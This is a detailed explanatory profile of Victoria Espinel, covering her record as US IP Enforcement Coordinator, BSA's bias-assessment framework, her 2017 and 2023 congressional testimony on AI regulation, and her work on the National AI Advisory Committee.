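# Victoria Espinel: BSA, the National AI Advisory Committee and the Case for "Trustworthy AI"

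## Who is Victoria Espinel, and what is BSA?

Victoria Espinel is an American lawyer who has run BSA, the trade association of business software companies, since September 2013. Before that she spent nearly four years as the first US Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator (IPEC), a White House post the press nicknamed "copyright czar". BSA was called the Business Software Alliance for years, then BSA | The Software Alliance for most of Espinel's time there, and has recently returned to the old name.

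BSA is a trade association, which companies join and fund so that it can make their shared case to governments. Its members mostly make enterprise software, meaning software for organisations, and many now build AI into their products, so Espinel, BSA's chief executive, is involved in AI policy. She testified to the Senate about AI in 2017 and 2023, and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. She can't write AI rules, but she can make her case to the people who do, on behalf of companies whose products those rules would cover.

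### From trade law to the White House

Espinel earned two degrees from Georgetown University and a master's in law from the London School of Economics. She then worked at the large law firms Covington & Burling and Sidley Austin. In 2001 she joined the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements, as senior counsel for intellectual property. In 2005 she became the first Assistant US Trade Representative for intellectual property and innovation, which made her the country's chief negotiator on patents, copyrights and trademarks. According to a D.C. Bar speaker biography, she led negotiations with more than 70 countries. From 2007 to 2009 she taught at George Mason University's law school and advised congressional staff on the same subjects.

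Congress created the IPEC post in October 2008 through the PRO-IP Act. Eight federal agencies helped protect intellectual property, and earlier attempts to coordinate them had gone badly. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, describes an interagency council from 1999 that never overcame its difficulties and a 2004 presidential initiative that did little to help set priorities. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Obama's 'copyright czar' showed independence* (2013), President Bush had opposed creating the IPEC post, and the Obama administration wasn't sure where to put it. It ended up in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. The Senate confirmed Espinel on 4 December 2009.

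Espinel's job carried less power than the word "czar" suggests. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator*, the coordinator chairs a committee of agencies, coordinates a joint strategic plan, helps agencies carry it out when asked, and recommends changes in the law to Congress. The coordinator may not direct any law enforcement agency, including the Justice Department, in its investigations or prosecutions. In 2010 the office consisted of Espinel, one permanent employee and four people on loan from other agencies.

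Her first major project was the White House's *2010 Joint Strategic Plan on Intellectual Property Enforcement*, which went to Congress in June 2010, less than seven months after her confirmation. Espinel's office had asked the public for comments, received more than 1,600, and posted them all online. The plan had 33 action items. Some called for new legal duties, such as requiring drug companies to notify the Food and Drug Administration when they learn of a counterfeit. Many concerned the government's internal workings, such as a shared database of cases to keep two agencies from unknowingly investigating the same counterfeiter.

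In the plan's appendix, Espinel's office was fairly candid about how bad the numbers in this field are. Many commenters cited an estimate that copyright piracy cost the US economy $58 billion and 373,375 jobs a year. The office included the estimate along with the objection that it assumes every pirated copy replaces a sale and that people who lose a job in one industry don't find one in another. GAO's auditors judged that the plan broadly covered what the PRO-IP Act required, but they criticized it for naming no responsible agency for about a third of the action items and for not estimating the resources the work would require.

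### Voluntary agreements and the 2011 e-mails

To combat online piracy, Espinel's office urged film and music companies, internet providers, advertising brokers, payment processors and search engines to work out agreements among themselves, while prosecutions continued. This was probably the realistic option for an official with a staff of five and no power to give orders.

Two such agreements followed. Nextgov's *Former IP czar to head software lobby group* (2013) reports that Espinel helped broker a 2011 deal between internet providers and entertainment companies. It let the providers disrupt the service of customers they suspected of pirating music and films over file-sharing networks. Its formal name was the Copyright Alert System, and critics called it "six strikes". In the second, in July 2013, eight companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo promised to cut the flow of advertising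 money to pirate sites. Espinel welcomed the deal in a White House blog post, *Coming Together to Combat Online Piracy and Counterfeiting*, and asked the companies to keep their practices transparent.

The first deal caused the trouble. In June 2011 Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, filed a freedom of information request for the government's records on it. The Office of Management and Budget released 189 pages that September and withheld 16 in full, according to Midpage's case summary, *Soghoian v. Office of Management and Budget* (2013). Wired reported on the e-mails in October 2011 and wrote of a "cozy relationship with Hollywood and the music industry's lobbying arms", in a passage that the Columbia Journalism Review quotes.

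The policy was no secret. The 2010 plan had openly called for talks of this kind, and Espinel had praised the finished deal in July 2011. Wong, in *White House Commends Agreement Reached Between ISPs And Industry*, quotes her describing it as consistent with the administration's principles on "privacy, free speech, competition and due process". The e-mails revealed that her office had been involved early, while the companies were still negotiating. Techdirt's *Government Can Keep Key Emails With Hollywood Lobbyists About 'Six Strikes' Secret* makes the more serious complaint that nobody had invited the public to take part. That complaint is hard to dismiss, because the deal set penalties for ordinary internet customers on suspicion, and neither a legislature nor a court had approved them.

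Soghoian sued for the missing papers. According to Techdirt, they included drafts of the agreement that entertainment lobbyists had shared with Espinel. OMB argued that the companies had handed the drafts over voluntarily and in confidence, and that officials need to be able to discuss policy privately before they settle on it. In March 2013 a federal judge ruled for OMB in *Soghoian v. Office of Management and Budget* (Lamberth, 2013). The ruling decided only that the office could keep the papers secret, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether it had been too close to Hollywood.

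In *U.S. IP Czar Proposes Limits on Civil Rights and Liberties* (2011), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, also attacked Espinel's proposals for new legislation. It objected in particular to her request that Congress expand federal wiretapping law, and it described the administration as captured by the entertainment business.

On the other side, Espinel had support from business, from organised labour and from consumer advocates. The US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both backed her office's work. Neither is much of an answer to the charge of favouring industry, since both had members who stood to gain from stricter enforcement. Praise from her likely opponents counts for more. Gigi Sohn ran Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, and told Nextgov that Espinel had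 understood the importance of balance and fair use in copyright policy. Mike Masnick of Techdirt had greeted the appointment by warning of "Hollywood's own representative in the White House". The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him later calling Espinel "actually interested in opposing viewpoints", even though he often disagreed with her. (The Review disclosed that it had taken money from the film studios' association to cover intellectual property, and said that the association had no influence on the content.)

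The best test of her independence came in January 2012, when Congress was debating the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Protect Intellectual Property Act (PIPA), two bills aimed at foreign pirate websites. Both would have interfered with the Domain Name System, the directory that computers use to find a website from its name. After two public petitions against the bills, the White House (2012) published a reply that Espinel wrote with Aneesh Chopra, the government's chief technology officer, and Howard Schmidt, its cybersecurity coordinator.

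The three officials wrote that the administration would not support a bill that reduced free expression, increased cybersecurity risk or undermined the internet's openness. They also objected that filtering the Domain Name System would push users towards unreliable and dangerous alternative directories while leaving the pirated goods available. But they called online piracy a real problem, asked Congress to pass a narrower law that same year, and told companies to pursue voluntary measures in the meantime. Public Knowledge called the statement "a fantastic sign".

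It is unclear how much of this was Espinel's doing, since three officials signed the text and it set out the administration's position. But she did sign a rejection of key parts of bills meant to help the industries she was supposedly working for. By the time she left in August 2013, the film studios' association was complaining that the White House had done too little about advertising on pirate sites. It seems fair to describe her as an official who shared the content industry's goals, took its calls and sometimes turned down its requests.

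### BSA before and after 2013

Intellectual Property Watch's *US IP Enforcement Coordinator Named To Lead Industry Group* (2013) reported that Espinel's next employer, BSA, had lobbied her office until she left. It called the move common for Washington officials like her and did not accuse her of breaking any rule. The 2010 plan does show an overlap of interests, though. Its appendix repeats figures BSA supplied on the software industry's jobs and output, and one of its 33 action items was a review of how to get federal contractors to use only legally licensed software, an issue central to BSA's business.

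That core business was fighting software piracy, which includes both outright counterfeiting and companies running more copies of a program than they have paid for. BSA lobbied against piracy and pursued offenders itself. Writing for people who manage software licences, Hall (2013), in *BSA appoints new President and Chief Executive*, described BSA's growth from a tiny office into a major lobbyist and a "frontline enforcement agency", and noted that much of the enforcement had fallen on smaller businesses. Robert Holleyman had led BSA from 1990 until April 2013. Williams (2013), in *Former chief IP enforcement officer to lead software group*, put BSA's revenue at $68 million.

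Espinel started at BSA on 3 September 2013. Its chairman at the time, Pascal Di Fronzo, was the general counsel of Autodesk, a design software company. He praised her expertise in trade policy, market access and intellectual property protection (Mann, 2013, *Ex-White House IP chief to head Software Alliance*). His list did not include AI, and there was no particular reason to include it in 2013.

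By 2020, BSA had expanded beyond intellectual property, according to *Espinel at home in global software policy*, a profile in CEO Update, a publication for association executives. The current biography on BSA's website lists Espinel's subjects as AI, privacy, cybersecurity, quantum computing and digital trade. The list shows what BSA now wants its chief executive to be known for. Intellectual property is no longer on it, though that doesn't prove that the anti-piracy work stopped.

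The D.C. Bar biography also credits Espinel with launching the Global Data Alliance and the Digital Transformation Network, through which BSA works with companies in more than 15 other industries. She also founded Software.org, a non-profit that researches software and its effects. Silicon Flatirons' *Victoria Espinel*, another speaker biography, describes Software.org as independent and nonpartisan. "Independent" overstates its separation from BSA, because its full name is Software.org: the BSA Foundation, and the same biography lists Espinel as president of both bodies. BSA uses Software.org's research directly in its lobbying. In her 2017 Senate testimony, Espinel told senators that Software.org was BSA's foundation and cited its finding that the software industry contributed more than $1.14 trillion to US output in 2016 and supported over 10.5 million jobs.

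### Whom Espinel speaks for

BSA's membership has changed a lot under Espinel, as the member lists in the footnotes of her two AI testimonies show. Espinel (2017), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, named 21 companies, and Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, named 39.

| Appears in | Members |
|---|---|
| Both testimonies (15) | Adobe, Autodesk, Bentley Systems, CNC/Mastercam, DocuSign, IBM, MathWorks, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, Siemens (its software arm), Splunk, Trend Micro, Trimble, Workday |
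| 2017 only (6) | ANSYS, Apple, CA Technologies, DataStax, SAS Institute, Symantec |
| 2023 only (24) | Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, Cisco, Databricks, Dropbox, Elastic, Graphisoft, Informatica, Juniper Networks, Kyndryl, Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Prokon, PTC, Rubrik, SAP, ServiceNow, Shopify, TriNet, Twilio, Unity, Zendesk, Zoom |

Not every company missing from the later list chose to leave. Broadcom bought CA Technologies in 2018, for example. But the membership has fairly clearly shifted toward companies that serve businesses. Apple, the biggest seller of consumer products on the 2017 list, is gone, and most of the newcomers sell other businesses online services such as data storage, security, customer support or payroll. Espinel's description of BSA changed in the same way, from the leading advocate for the "global software industry" when she introduced it to the senators in 2017 to that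 of the "global enterprise software industry" in 2023.

The 2023 list does not include Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, so apart from Microsoft, Espinel was not speaking for the companies that most people then associated with AI chatbots. Her members typically sold AI as a feature inside a tool that other businesses bought. Workday and TriNet, for instance, sell software for managing employees, and a law about AI in hiring or promotion could apply to both them and every customer that uses their products. Such companies have a large stake in how the law divides duties between seller and customer.

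## What do Espinel and BSA mean by trustworthy AI?

When Espinel talks about trust in AI, she mostly means that the companies making and using a system have looked for ways it could treat people unfairly, fixed what they could, and kept a record of the work. In 2017 she expected companies to do this for commercial reasons. By 2023 she was urging Congress to make it compulsory. The method comes from a document BSA published in 2021.

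### Trust without new duties

In December 2017 Espinel told a Senate subcommittee that AI is "simply a tool". She said most AI systems advise people and don't act on their own, citing examples such as fraud detection and crop monitoring. She accepted that people might reasonably worry about bias, jobs and how these systems work, but she treated this as a matter of consumer confidence. She said companies would need to give the public meaningful information about their systems, though the tools for doing that were still in development, and she proposed no law to require it.

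Espinel wanted the government to help AI develop. She asked Congress to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, under which agencies would publish their non-sensitive data in usable form. She also wanted trade agreements to protect the flow of data across borders, and more public money for research, education and job training. These requests are sensible enough, and they are also what companies short of data and programmers would want.

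*Digital Decision-Making* (2019), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, shows that Espinel was more revealing when senators questioned her. Senator Brian Schatz asked how anyone could know what was inside a policing algorithm if the vendor wouldn't explain it. Espinel suggested better training for data scientists, more diverse teams, more research, and fixing bias quickly when companies discover it. Later in the hearing she objected to any rule that would force companies to hand their algorithms or source code to a government agency. In written answers afterwards, she was reluctant to set "bright line rules" on where AI is inappropriate. She also argued that BSA's members already had strong incentives to make their AI reliable, because customers wouldn't adopt AI they didn't trust.

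This position was fairly common at the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was not representing a trade association, also told the senators at the hearing that AI needed no special regulations.

### The 2021 framework, step by step

On 8 June 2021, BSA (2021) called on governments to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Espinel's support for a law therefore predates ChatGPT by well over a year. In the same announcement, she noted that the European Union had already begun work on AI legislation. That may explain part of the change, since BSA had a stake in what a law would contain once one looked likely.

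BSA released its own guide that day, *Confronting Bias*, on finding and reducing AI bias, which it defines as systematically and unjustifiably worse outcomes for particular demographic groups. Part of the guide covers who in a company should write the policies, who should check the engineers, and which executives should decide whether a risky product goes ahead. The rest is about the impact assessment, a documented review of the harms a system could cause and the steps taken to reduce them.

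A company first decides whether a system needs a full assessment, based on how much the system could affect people's lives, where it will operate, how closely a human will oversee it, and whether its training data describes people.

If the answer is yes, the design team writes down what problem the system should solve, what the model predicts, who will use it, and how someone might misuse it. The team also picks a measure of fairness and records why it chose that one. BSA cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The team then lists the groups of people the system could affect, the possible harms to each, and what it did about them. If it leaves a risk in place, it has to record why it considered the risk acceptable.

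Next, the team records where the data came from, who created it and what is missing, and compares the people in it with the people the system will be used to assess. One of BSA's examples is a British medical school that built an admissions tool from its past decisions. The school had marked down women and racial minorities who had the same credentials as other applicants, and the tool reproduced that bias.

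During development, the team has to justify the variables it feeds into the model. Other variables can stand in for race or sex, so leaving those two out doesn't eliminate bias. The team then tests the model's error rates across demographic groups, using the fairness measure it chose at the start, and documents any changes it makes. Employees who didn't build the system should review the results.

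After launch, someone has to be responsible for the system's outputs, and the company needs a plan for detecting failures and switching the system off safely. The company checks whether the real-world data has drifted from the training data, and it sets a schedule for reviews. For consequential decisions, BSA also recommends giving the people affected a way to appeal.

This document is more serious than statements of AI principles that promise good behavior usually are, because it specifies what an engineer should write down and when. However, it covers only bias, which is just one of the ways AI can go wrong.

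### What Espinel asked Congress for in 2023

In September 2023 Espinel told a Senate subcommittee that best-practice documents like BSA's were "not enough". She asked for a law requiring companies to do three things:

1. Establish risk management programmes to identify and reduce risks across AI systems.
2. Conduct impact assessments every year for high-risk uses of AI.
3. Publicly certify that they have met these requirements.

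Espinel made the same three requests to a House subcommittee that October. The phrase "across AI systems" suggests that a company's risk programme would cover all its AI. But elsewhere in the Senate testimony, she describes the programme as a duty for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI, so a company that only made harmless tools might not need one.

Espinel suggested that companies could build their programmes on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and assigning responsibilities. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding which to tackle first and acting on them.

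NIST also says that a trustworthy AI system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. Espinel's Senate testimony names privacy, explainability and fairness as examples. She also passed on NIST's warning that these qualities can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect its fairness.

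Her definition of high-risk use covers only AI systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, or for access to physical places of public accommodation, such as hotels and shops.

She also wanted the law to distinguish between developers, the companies that design or produce an AI system, and deployers, the companies that use it. The developer knows what went into the training data, while the deployer knows how its staff use the system and whether anyone has complained. In her House testimony, Espinel proposed that developers carry out "design evaluations" and deployers carry out impact assessments. These duties would apply when a system is "specifically designed to make consequential decisions", or when a company uses it to make them.

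### A bank buys a loan-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants. Credit is on the high-risk list, so both companies would have work to do.

| | Software maker (developer) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | It designed the system for credit decisions | It uses the system for credit decisions |
| Main document | Design evaluation | Annual impact assessment |
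| What it is best placed to describe | Training data, known limitations, intended uses | Actual use, human oversight, complaints |
| Other duties | Risk management programme, public certification | Risk management programme, public certification |

BSA's 2021 framework gives some idea of what the maker's share would involve, because several of its examples are about lending. The maker can use income, even though it correlates with gender, because it is obviously relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. Shoe size should be left out because it also correlates with gender but isn't relevant to repayment.

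A harder case is whether the applicant owns a Mac or a PC. Researchers found that this may help predict repayment, but BSA warns that Mac ownership correlates closely with race. BSA's rule is to use such a variable only if it has a strong logical relationship to what the system predicts. The type of computer presumably fails that test, even though including it might make the scores more accurate, so somebody at the lender has to decide when to accept less accurate scores.

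The bank would then check that its applicants resemble the people in the training data, teach its loan officers what the scores do and don't show, and watch for the system getting worse. In BSA's scheme, how the two companies divide the work depends on the product. The maker does most of it if every customer gets the same fixed model, and the two share it if the bank retrains the model on its own data. If the maker builds a custom model from the bank's data, most of the work falls on the bank. That seems generous to the maker, since its engineers still train the model.

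Espinel used font prediction as an example of everyday AI with few risks. If the bank's word processor suggested fonts, nobody would have to do an impact assessment for that feature, because it wouldn't determine anyone's eligibility for anything.

### Would it have caught the hospital algorithm?

One example in Espinel's Senate testimony is an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients in urgent need of care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for future needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients because they had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

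An impact assessment could have caught this. BSA's checklist asks what the model is intended to predict, and a team that wrote down "spending" and then asked who gets less healthcare would have come close to finding the flaw. But a less curious team could have tested whether the model predicted spending accurately, found that it did, and moved on. A team of researchers exposed the problem, which is awkward for a proposal that relies on companies to check themselves.

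It's also unclear whether this algorithm would count as high-risk. Espinel's list covers systems that "determine" eligibility, and in 2017 she stressed that the vast majority of AI systems only give advice. If Congress copied her wording and courts read it strictly, a company could argue that its software only makes a recommendation and that the doctor or loan officer determines eligibility. BSA's 2021 framework is better on this point because it warns that having a human involved does not make a system free from risk.

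### Does trust sell software?

Espinel argues that regulation is good for the economy and for the companies selling AI. In her account, people and businesses will only adopt AI that they trust, good rules create trust, and countries that adopt AI widely will see the most growth. She made this argument most strongly in *America leads the world in AI* (2023), published in Fortune the day before the Senate hearing, where she wrote that governments must "first" establish strong laws that build trust.

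The evidence she gave the Senate doesn't really support this. She cited a forecast that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, but that isn't evidence that a law would increase adoption. She also cited surveys showing that Americans worry about AI making important life decisions. That is a decent reason to focus on high-risk uses, but it doesn't show that those worries stop anyone from buying software. In the same testimony, she described airlines, farmers, retailers and manufacturers already using AI without the law she was asking for.

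The 2017 hearing makes the argument look even weaker. Espinel believed then that companies would behave well without regulation because they needed customers' trust, but in 2023 she used that same need as a reason to regulate them. Both can be true if customers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, because a legal minimum would then keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But that claim about customers needs its own evidence.

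A better argument for a law is that market pressure may never fix a system that harms people who aren't the software company's customers. In the loan example, the customer is the bank, but a bad score hurts the applicant, who didn't choose the software and may not know it exists. The bank could be happy with a system that wrongly turns down a small group of people. This argument holds even if the law doesn't increase sales.

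Espinel also said she wanted a US law because it would give the country more say over the rules other governments were writing, including the EU's AI Act, which was nearly finished. The law she proposed would have been fairly easy for BSA's members to comply with. She pointed out that three states already required impact assessments for some uses of personal data and that seven more soon would, so many companies could have adapted a process they already had.

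### Who checks the company's work?

Under the 2023 proposal, a company would assess its own system each year, then certify that it had done so and that it had a risk programme. The certificate wouldn't cover how well the system worked, and Espinel didn't ask for outside audits or for companies to publish their assessments. A company could therefore certify truthfully without the public learning how often its system gets things wrong.

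Other people were asking Congress for more at around the same time, though they weren't responding to BSA. Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard, called in June 2023 for investment in independent auditing and legal protection for it. She pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act and a New York City law on automated hiring tools already required third-party audits. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted outside checks. According to Akin Gump (2023), a law firm that took notes at a Senate hearing that May, he said that companies should test their own systems but that audits were "also very important". (The notes say "dependent audits", which must be a slip for "independent", since the question was about independent testing labs.)

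BSA's published position is that companies should check their AI systems themselves. In a filing from early 2022, BSA wrote that the public should be assured of thorough vetting and continuous monitoring "by the companies that develop and/or deploy" the systems. The 2021 framework values independent review, but the reviewers it describes are colleagues from another team. It suggests consulting outside experts mainly when a company's own staff lack the right knowledge or diversity.

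BSA has a reasonable point about fixed standards. With 21 competing definitions of fairness, an auditor can't simply measure whether a system is "fair", and a detailed rulebook would quickly go out of date. But audits are still possible. In 2017 Felten described to the Senate Commerce Committee an approach that avoids much of the problem, in which developers state exactly which safety or fairness properties their system has and support the claim with detailed evidence. An outsider could check such a claim without settling what fairness means in general.

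The Senate proposal also had no enforcement mechanism beyond the public certificate. In the House testimony, Espinel added that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, should be able to review assessments and design evaluations "as part of an appropriate investigation". This is a real improvement, because companies have a reason to do assessments properly if an investigator might read them, but investigations usually start after something has gone wrong.

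She was much more specific in the privacy part of the same testimony, where she supported enforcement by both the FTC and state attorneys general, new rulemaking powers, and fines for first-time violators. She asked for none of these in the AI part.

Espinel asked for "nationwide rules" on AI, which could mean a single national standard or a minimum that states can add to. She did not ask for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On privacy, she said a federal law should build on the protections states had already enacted.

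### Whom the proposal leaves alone

Splitting duties between developer and deployer makes practical sense, since a software company can't monitor every bank that uses its product. The split also suits BSA's members, who mostly sell software to other businesses, because it limits their responsibility for what those customers do.

The clearest example is in the House testimony. The year before, the committee had passed a bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, that included a civil rights provision. Espinel said BSA strongly supported the provision's objective, but she asked the committee not to apply it to service providers, the companies that process data on behalf of others. She worried that a provider could be held responsible for a customer's discrimination that it had no way of knowing about. That concern is fair for a company that only stores the data, but much less convincing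 for one that supplies the scoring model. In the hospital case, the flaw was in the algorithm's design.

The words "specifically designed" could matter even more. They clearly cover a company that builds a loan-scoring system, but a company that sells a general-purpose AI model could say it didn't design the model for any particular use, and leave the whole burden to any bank that used it for lending. On the most natural reading of Espinel's wording, the makers of the most capable AI models could often avoid the design evaluation.

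Deliberate misuse gets little attention too. Espinel told both chambers that nobody should use AI to commit crimes, facilitate cyberattacks or cause physical harm, and that everyone should agree on these objectives. But her yearly assessments apply only to decisions about eligibility. A model that helped someone write malicious software would not trigger one, because it wouldn't be used to decide who gets a job or a loan. The company's general risk programme, if it had one, might cover the problem, but Espinel didn't say what such a programme would have to do about it.

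Espinel was open about starting with familiar problems. She wrote in Fortune that nobody yet fully understood what AI would do, including generative AI, but that Congress could still set basic rules for the risks that were already clear. That is a defensible way to get a first law passed, but it meant that her 2023 proposal focused on problems such as biased loan decisions and barely addressed what the most powerful models might make possible.

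## What did Espinel do on the National AI Advisory Committee?

Espinel was one of the first members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President on AI. She chaired its working group on trustworthy AI in the first year and later co-chaired its group on international collaboration. The committee's first report, in May 2023, made ten recommendations on trustworthy AI, and the government later took steps close to three of them. It's hard to tell how much of this was Espinel's work, because the report is a joint text and the committee's records contain few words of her own.

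### How the committee worked

Congress created the committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the Act, it advises on 13 subjects, including American competitiveness in AI, the effects on workers, and who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law. It has no power to make rules, and the President does not have to follow its advice.

The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's members. According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), there were 487 nominations for the first places. On 14 April 2022 the Commerce Department named 27 people to unpaid three-year terms. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists them with their employers. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, administered the committee. This was slightly awkward because the committee later recommended wider use of NIST's own framework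 and more money for NIST.

At its first meeting, in May 2022, the committee split into five working groups, and each member joined two. FedScoop's *National AI Advisory Committee establishes 5 working groups* reported that Espinel would lead the Leadership in Trustworthy AI group. She also joined the US Leadership and Competitiveness group, which looked at how the federal government organised its AI work. The trustworthy AI group had ten other members: five academics, executives from IBM and Salesforce, the heads of two start-ups that sell tools for managing AI risk, and Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society.

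### Ten recommendations on trustworthy AI

The May 2023 report does not necessarily reflect Espinel's own views. The working groups developed it, the full committee agreed on it, and NAIAC warned that it might not represent any one member's complete opinion. A contractor may also have worked on it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, points out that in July 2022 NIST announced a contract for the Institute for Defense Analyses to research and draft the committee's reports. CAIDP asked the committee to justify this or have its members write the report themselves.

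The trustworthy AI part has five objectives and ten actions. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matched parts of that order to the committee's earlier advice.

| Objective | Actions recommended in May 2023 | Match in the executive order, by the committee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Put trustworthy AI governance into practice | Wider use of the NIST AI RMF | Several agencies to adopt the framework |
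| Strengthen AI leadership and funding in the White House and across government | Fill vacant AI posts; fund the National AI Initiative Office; create a Chief Responsible AI Officer; create an Emerging Technology Council; fund NIST's AI work | A White House AI Council, matched to the Emerging Technology Council; nothing for the other four |
| Strengthen AI leadership in agencies | Put a senior official in charge of AI at each agency; carry out existing laws and orders on AI | A Chief AI Officer at each agency; nothing for the second action |
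| Help small and medium-sized organisations | Set up a task force of several agencies | Nothing listed |
| Keep AI lawful and widen opportunity | More resources for civil rights enforcement | Nothing listed |

The recommendation on the NIST framework is the closest to what Espinel later told Congress. The committee wanted the President to order at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. It also suggested that OMB could steer agencies towards contractors that used the framework or something similar. That would have put some pressure on companies, including BSA's members, without a new law.

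The proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer would have coordinated AI work across the federal agencies. The committee had decent evidence that this coordination was needed. The National AI Initiative Office, the White House office responsible for it, had mostly operated with three full-time employees on loan from elsewhere, and had lacked a director since August 2022. A 2019 executive order had told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. The committee cited *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, in which Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford found that 36 of 40 agencies had published no plan. Ho also sat on the committee.

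For smaller organisations, the committee proposed a body that government, charities and industry would fund together. It would test practical methods for making AI trustworthy, train people to use them, and give away its materials. The committee said commercial considerations shouldn't guide the body's work.

On civil rights, the committee supported at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department. The department listed one attorney for its programme on civil rights and AI and had asked for 24 full-time employees. The committee also wanted the government to work out whether investigators needed more power to demand documents, because they often can't see how a company's AI tool works. Espinel had opposed forced disclosure of algorithms in 2017, but the committee only proposed studying whether more power was needed, so her support for the report doesn't show that she had changed her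 mind.

Most of the ten actions concern how the government organises and funds itself. None calls for a law requiring companies to assess their high-risk AI, though BSA had publicly supported such a law since 2021. One likely reason is that the committee was writing mainly for the President, who can't pass laws.

### Did the government follow the committee's advice?

In a one-page summary of its work, NAIAC (2024) stated that the executive order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The best evidence for this is the requirement that each agency put a senior official in charge of AI. The committee had suggested imposing it through an executive order, followed by guidance from OMB. The administration did roughly that, with the October order and an OMB memorandum in March 2024.

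But these matches don't prove that the committee influenced the order. Some agencies already had a responsible AI officer, and other groups had proposed a White House body to coordinate technology policy before the committee did. The order also launched a pilot of a shared national resource for AI research, which the committee had recommended, but the order credits an earlier task force for that idea. The committee probably added support for proposals already circulating in Washington, but nobody has shown that the order would have been different without it.

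The government clearly did not act on some of the committee's advice. In 2023 the committee asked for at least six full-time staff at the National AI Initiative Office, and in early 2025 it was still asking for the office to be fully staffed. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

### What Espinel said and how she voted

Members could add personal statements to the Year 1 report, and Espinel's is the best record of what she wanted from it. She wrote that the success of AI products "will depend on public trust and confidence in those technologies", the same commercial argument she made to Congress. Most of her statement is about the NIST framework, which she wanted the government to use and to promote among private companies.

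She didn't ask for legislation there, but she did in her Senate testimony four months later. The two positions are compatible, though she asked for considerably more in the Senate.

The committee reorganised in its second year and no longer had a group called trustworthy AI. A group on safety, trust and rights took over much of that subject. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a membership page from January 2025, lists Haven as one of that group's three chairs and doesn't list Espinel among its members. By then she co-chaired the International Collaboration group with Navrina Singh of the start-up Credo AI.

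The group's plans in February 2024 included working with allies on AI standards and helping emerging economies build their AI abilities. This international work suited Espinel, a former trade negotiator. According to her biography in the Year 1 report, President Obama had earlier appointed her to the Advisory Committee on Trade Policy and Negotiations, the main outside group advising the government on trade. The biography gives no dates for that post and doesn't mention any work on AI or digital trade there.

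A few of her votes are public. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that she attended the 22 February 2024 meeting in person and voted "approve with edits" on four documents about police use of AI. One set out a plan of work, and the other three called on federal law enforcement agencies to disclose more about the AI they use and to publish policies for high-risk tools. The minutes name several members who asked questions about these documents or suggested changes, but Espinel isn't among them.

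In October 2023 the committee published a statement that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", which broadly fits Espinel's focus on problems such as biased loan decisions. But a month later it recommended a trial system for reporting harm from AI after its release, which goes beyond the yearly company assessments she had asked Congress for.

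### Was there a conflict of interest?

In its announcement of Espinel's appointment, BSA (2022) quoted her as "thrilled" to serve with representatives of IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, all BSA members. Espinel and those four representatives held five of the committee's 27 seats.

Thirteen of the first 27 members, including Espinel, came from industry, just short of a majority. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic each had a seat. Seven members came from universities and seven from non-profit organisations, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute, which had organised labour's only seat.

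The members were special government employees, which brought them under federal ethics law. Each had to file a financial disclosure and certify that they weren't a registered lobbyist. They also had to stay out of discussions and votes on matters in which they or their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applied.

These rules fit the head of a trade association poorly. The lobbying rule depends on whether the individual has registered as a lobbyist, so someone can run an organisation that lobbies and still qualify. The rule on financial interests concerns the member's own employer. Microsoft has an obvious stake in a recommendation that affects software sales, but BSA's stake is less direct, even though its members fund it and many of them sell software to the government.

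Federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use, but they could leave out common commercial products. In one of its February 2024 votes, for example, the committee recommended narrowing that exception for law enforcement. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself, and Espinel voted in favour with edits. The minutes give no reason for his recusal, and members from IBM and Amazon voted, so it doesn't show that Espinel should have recused herself. Her vote was for more disclosure about the kind of product that BSA's members sell, which suggests she wasn't using her seat to protect them.

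BSA also reached the committee through its representative Aaron Cooper, who spoke at a September 2023 session on copyright and generative AI. The other speakers came from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and Creative Commons, which promotes free licences.

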